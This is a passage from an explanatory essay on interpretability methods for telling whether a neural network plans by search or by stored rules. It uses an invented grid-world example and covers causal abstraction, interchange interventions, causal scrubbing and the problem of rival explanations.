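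In the new layout, the lookup network finds nothing in the middle column, retrieves the straight route, and runs into the wall. The table shows what each network should do after each edit.

| Edit | Search network, familiar layout | Lookup network, familiar layout | Search network, new layout | Lookup network, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top route | Top route | Top route | Runs into wall |
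| Plan replaced with the bottom route | Bottom route | Bottom route | Bottom route | Bottom route |
| Top gap closed in the internal map | Bottom route | Bottom route | Bottom route | Runs into wall |
| Represented prize lowered to 4 | Stays | Top route | Stays | Runs into wall |
| Scores of the two routes swapped | Bottom route | Top route (no scores to swap) | Bottom route | Runs into wall |

Editing the plan works every time in both networks. This result cannot distinguish them, because they differ only in how they produce the plan and the edit takes effect after that. In the new layout, the edit even lets the lookup network reach a goal it could not have reached by itself.

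Closing the top gap in the familiar layout doesn't distinguish the networks either, because the lookup network has an entry for a wall with only a bottom gap. A map edit is evidence against stored routes only if it creates a layout for which the network has no entry. The edits that added connections to the maze transformers' maps did this, because they created loops and the training mazes had none.

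Lowering the prize separates these two networks, but a slightly better lookup network could have an extra rule to stay put whenever the prize is below 6 points, which is right for the familiar layout. Researchers could detect such a network by lowering the prize to 8 and closing the top gap at the same time. With either edit alone, the agent should still set out, because it can earn 8 − 6 = 2 points by the top route or 12 − 10 = 2 by the bottom one. With both, the only remaining route earns 8 − 10 = −2, so the search network should stay. The improved lookup network would take the bottom route and lose 2 points. Unlike the search network, it would need another rule to handle this combination.

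### Standards for showing that a plan guides behaviour

If a plan representation causes behaviour, inserting a plan should produce the planned behaviour. If it doesn't, the representation may be a by-product of decisions the network makes elsewhere. Even if it does, the inserted plan might work through a pathway the network does not normally use. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list the absence of such dormant pathways among the assumptions behind activation patching.

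Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often describe a component as "the" mechanism after showing only that changing it is enough to change behaviour. Researchers should therefore also test whether the plan is necessary, by erasing it in a run where the network would normally follow it. If erasing a plan to take the top route stops the agent from taking that route, the plan matters in ordinary operation.

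The edit should also be specific, which researchers can check with random vectors and matched donor runs. The grid tests this somewhat better than the Sokoban shortcut levels because the agent can stay put, so an agent disturbed by the edit need not end up on the bottom route.

The intermediate steps should fit the edited ending. If researchers change only the end of the plan while the network is still building it, so that the agent will reach the goal from below, the first move should change from up to down. If the first move stays the same, the ending does not guide the earlier steps. If the earlier steps change but do not lead to the new ending, as seemed to happen in the Qwen couplets, the edit has only disrupted those steps.

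The lookup network would fail this last test because it retrieves whole routes. But a network that uses backward chaining could pass without considering any alternative. Passing is therefore good evidence that a network constructs its plan, but not that it chose that plan over another.

### Standards for showing search

Search, as defined at the start, requires a choice based on predicted results. The most direct evidence for it would be that a network changes its choice when researchers edit a predicted result and leave the plan alone. As in the test with three doors, the right action after the edit should be one that the network chose in neither of the two runs involved. Combining two edits, as with the gap and the prize, makes it less likely that a separate rule for each would produce the right action.

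Evidence of search should also include at least one alternative that the network evaluated and rejected. Two active candidates, such as "rabbit" and "habit", are not enough. Competition between candidates, as in the Sokoban network's winner-takes-all mechanism, is not enough either, because learned rules can also produce it.

A better test would edit the route the network rejected. In the grid, researchers could add a 5-point bonus to the bottom route in the network's map. This should raise that route's score from 2 to 7, above the top route's unchanged score of 6, and make the search network switch. If they then lengthened the bottom route in the map by two moves, its score should fall to 5 and the network should switch back. A score that follows these changes is a prediction about the route, whereas a fixed preference for one gap over another would not follow them.

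These responses should also generalise to layouts unlike those in training, with the same probes and steering vectors. Even the small grid has about 8.4 million possible layouts, because each of the 23 squares besides S and G can be open or walled. A complete table would need an entry for each layout, whereas a search network can use the same procedure in all of them.

Good performance in new situations is weak evidence of search by itself. Othello-GPT almost always predicts legal moves in games it has never seen, apparently by recombining local rules. Poor performance does not rule out search either, because the Sokoban network failed on large boards when the signals that extend its paths faded. It is more informative to edit the network's predictions in new layouts and check whether its choices still change correctly.

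### Search and rules on a continuum

The two invented networks are extremes, and a real network may lie between them, as Jenner suggested about Leela. Many search programs use learned rules to decide which options to examine, so finding such rules in a network does not rule out search.

In the discussion under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one commenter argued that the distinction may depend on how closely we look. A short program for finding legal moves runs on a processor as a long series of local checks. If a transformer performed all these checks at once, they could look like many unrelated rules even though they implemented a single algorithm.

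Another commenter pointed out that a transformer cannot track an Othello game by updating a finished board after each move, because the finished board exists only in a late layer, which the early layers at the next move cannot read. Rules that are usually right, and whose errors later layers can correct, may be close to the best this architecture can do. If so, finding such rules is stronger evidence about transformers than about whether the network learned an algorithm.

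The first commenter also suggested a way to keep the distinction. In circuit theory, each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a problem for inputs of every size takes a family of circuits. The family is called uniform if a single program can generate all its circuits. By analogy, a network's local rules would amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate them all. Othello-GPT's rules might meet this standard if the rule for A4 were one case of a pattern that held for every square and direction, but not if each square had its own rules.

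This reply is good but incomplete, because a lookup table can also have a short description. "For every layout, store the best route" describes a full table for the grid, and a programmer could use a search algorithm to fill it in. A network trained to imitate a search program, as Leela's was, could in principle end up with something like this table. So the description has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

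Once it does, the continuum is less of a problem. Researchers can find many edits for which the search account and the best rule-based account predict different choices, then count how often the network's choices match each prediction. They might match the search account in 90% of cases on grids like those in training and in only 40% on larger ones. These rates would describe the network better than a yes or no, and would show how far it still chooses by predicted results in new situations.

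### Testing the steps of an algorithm

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for testing whether a network's intermediate steps match an algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect on the answer as changing that part.

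Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it computes x + y at some location L₁ and then adds z. To test this, a researcher performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching combined with an exact prediction from the algorithm:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the activation at L₁, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9.
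3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again with the saved activation at L₁. The output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If L₁ held the sum of all three numbers and the network passed it on, the output would be 15. If the network did not use L₁, the output would stay at 6, even if a probe could read x + y from it. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

The method can also give a negative result. Geiger and colleagues applied it to two networks that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The one based on the language model BERT got 88% of test examples right and partly matched the structure of a logical algorithm. The other got 46% right and showed no such structure. However, researchers can test only the algorithms and locations they think of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that testing the wrong ones might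 miss a structure that is there.

Causal scrubbing, the method that Brinkmann and colleagues used on the tree-climbing transformer, tests the same kind of hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should not change the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues treat a hypothesis as a claim about which activations are interchangeable. Suppose a network computes x + y + z, and the hypothesis is that L₁ represents only x + y. The L₁ activation from a run on (0, 3, 7) can then replace the one from a run on (1, 2, 3), because x + y is 3 in both, and the output should stay at 6. If L₁ held the sum of all three numbers, the output would become 10.

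The same tests apply to the grid. The search hypothesis has a variable for the length of each route and one for the prize:

choice = the best of (prize − top length), (prize − bottom length) and 0

Copying the top route's length from a layout where that route takes 12 moves should make the agent choose the bottom route. Copying it from a differently shaped layout where the top route also takes 6 moves should not change the agent's choice.

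Even perfect results on both tests would not show whether L₁ holds the sum of x and y or still holds them separately. If it holds them separately, the interchange carries over both 4 and 5, and the output is still 12. The scrubbing swap carries over 0 and 3, and the output is still 6. Researchers could tell the difference by finding a part of L₁ that changes x alone, which would not exist if L₁ held only the sum. Similarly, in the grid, a location that holds the walls along the top route could pass in place of one that holds the route's length.

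### When rival explanations pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations could pass such tests in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that might compute the function on its own.

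The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had, on average, about 536 interpretations as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. They also tested two algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. This suggests that a plan hypothesis will have fewer alternatives if it has to explain several behaviours of the same network. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but the researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem of competing explanations to disappear at larger scales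 should show why.

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Most studies use a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input.

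Their experiments found a match even in networks that could not do the task. They used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With a complex map, they obtained 100% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained language models with random weights, so much of the match must have come from the map itself. In the same way, a sufficiently complex map might find "route scores" in the lookup network, where none exist.

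Two of their results suggest that researchers looking for search can guard against this by preferring simple maps and testing them on layouts that weren't used to fit them. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training. The complex maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the data used to fit them.

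But a simple map can miss a variable that the network does represent. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and they give no general rule for how complex a map should be. Failing to find scores for rejected plans with a linear probe is therefore inconclusive, and so is finding them with a complex map, which may have computed the scores itself.

Joshi and colleagues describe the gap between evidence and claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the first level, association, researchers test whether two things occur together, as they do with a probe. At the second, intervention, they change something and observe what happens, as they do with steering. At the third, counterfactuals, they determine what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not by itself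 support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

Neural networks are easier to study in this respect than most systems, because researchers can run the same input again with one component changed. But it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. If researchers remove the comparison from the search network, for instance, they could leave both routes active, make the network choose at random, or give it the top route by default. Each version is a different test of what the network would have done without comparing.

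Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "validation is not identification". An explanation can score well without being the only one that fits the results. They ask researchers to state the assumptions behind each causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it were false. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section dedicated to such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders worked from those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so this is weak evidence about the main text.

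Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Researchers who want to know whether the network searches don't need one either, because two explanations that locate the same comparison of predicted results in different neurons lead to the same answer. But the researchers do need to rule out every explanation in which the network never makes such a comparison. To do that, they should build the best rule-based account they can, fit it with the same kind of map and as much data as the search account, and choose edits for which the two accounts predict different actions.
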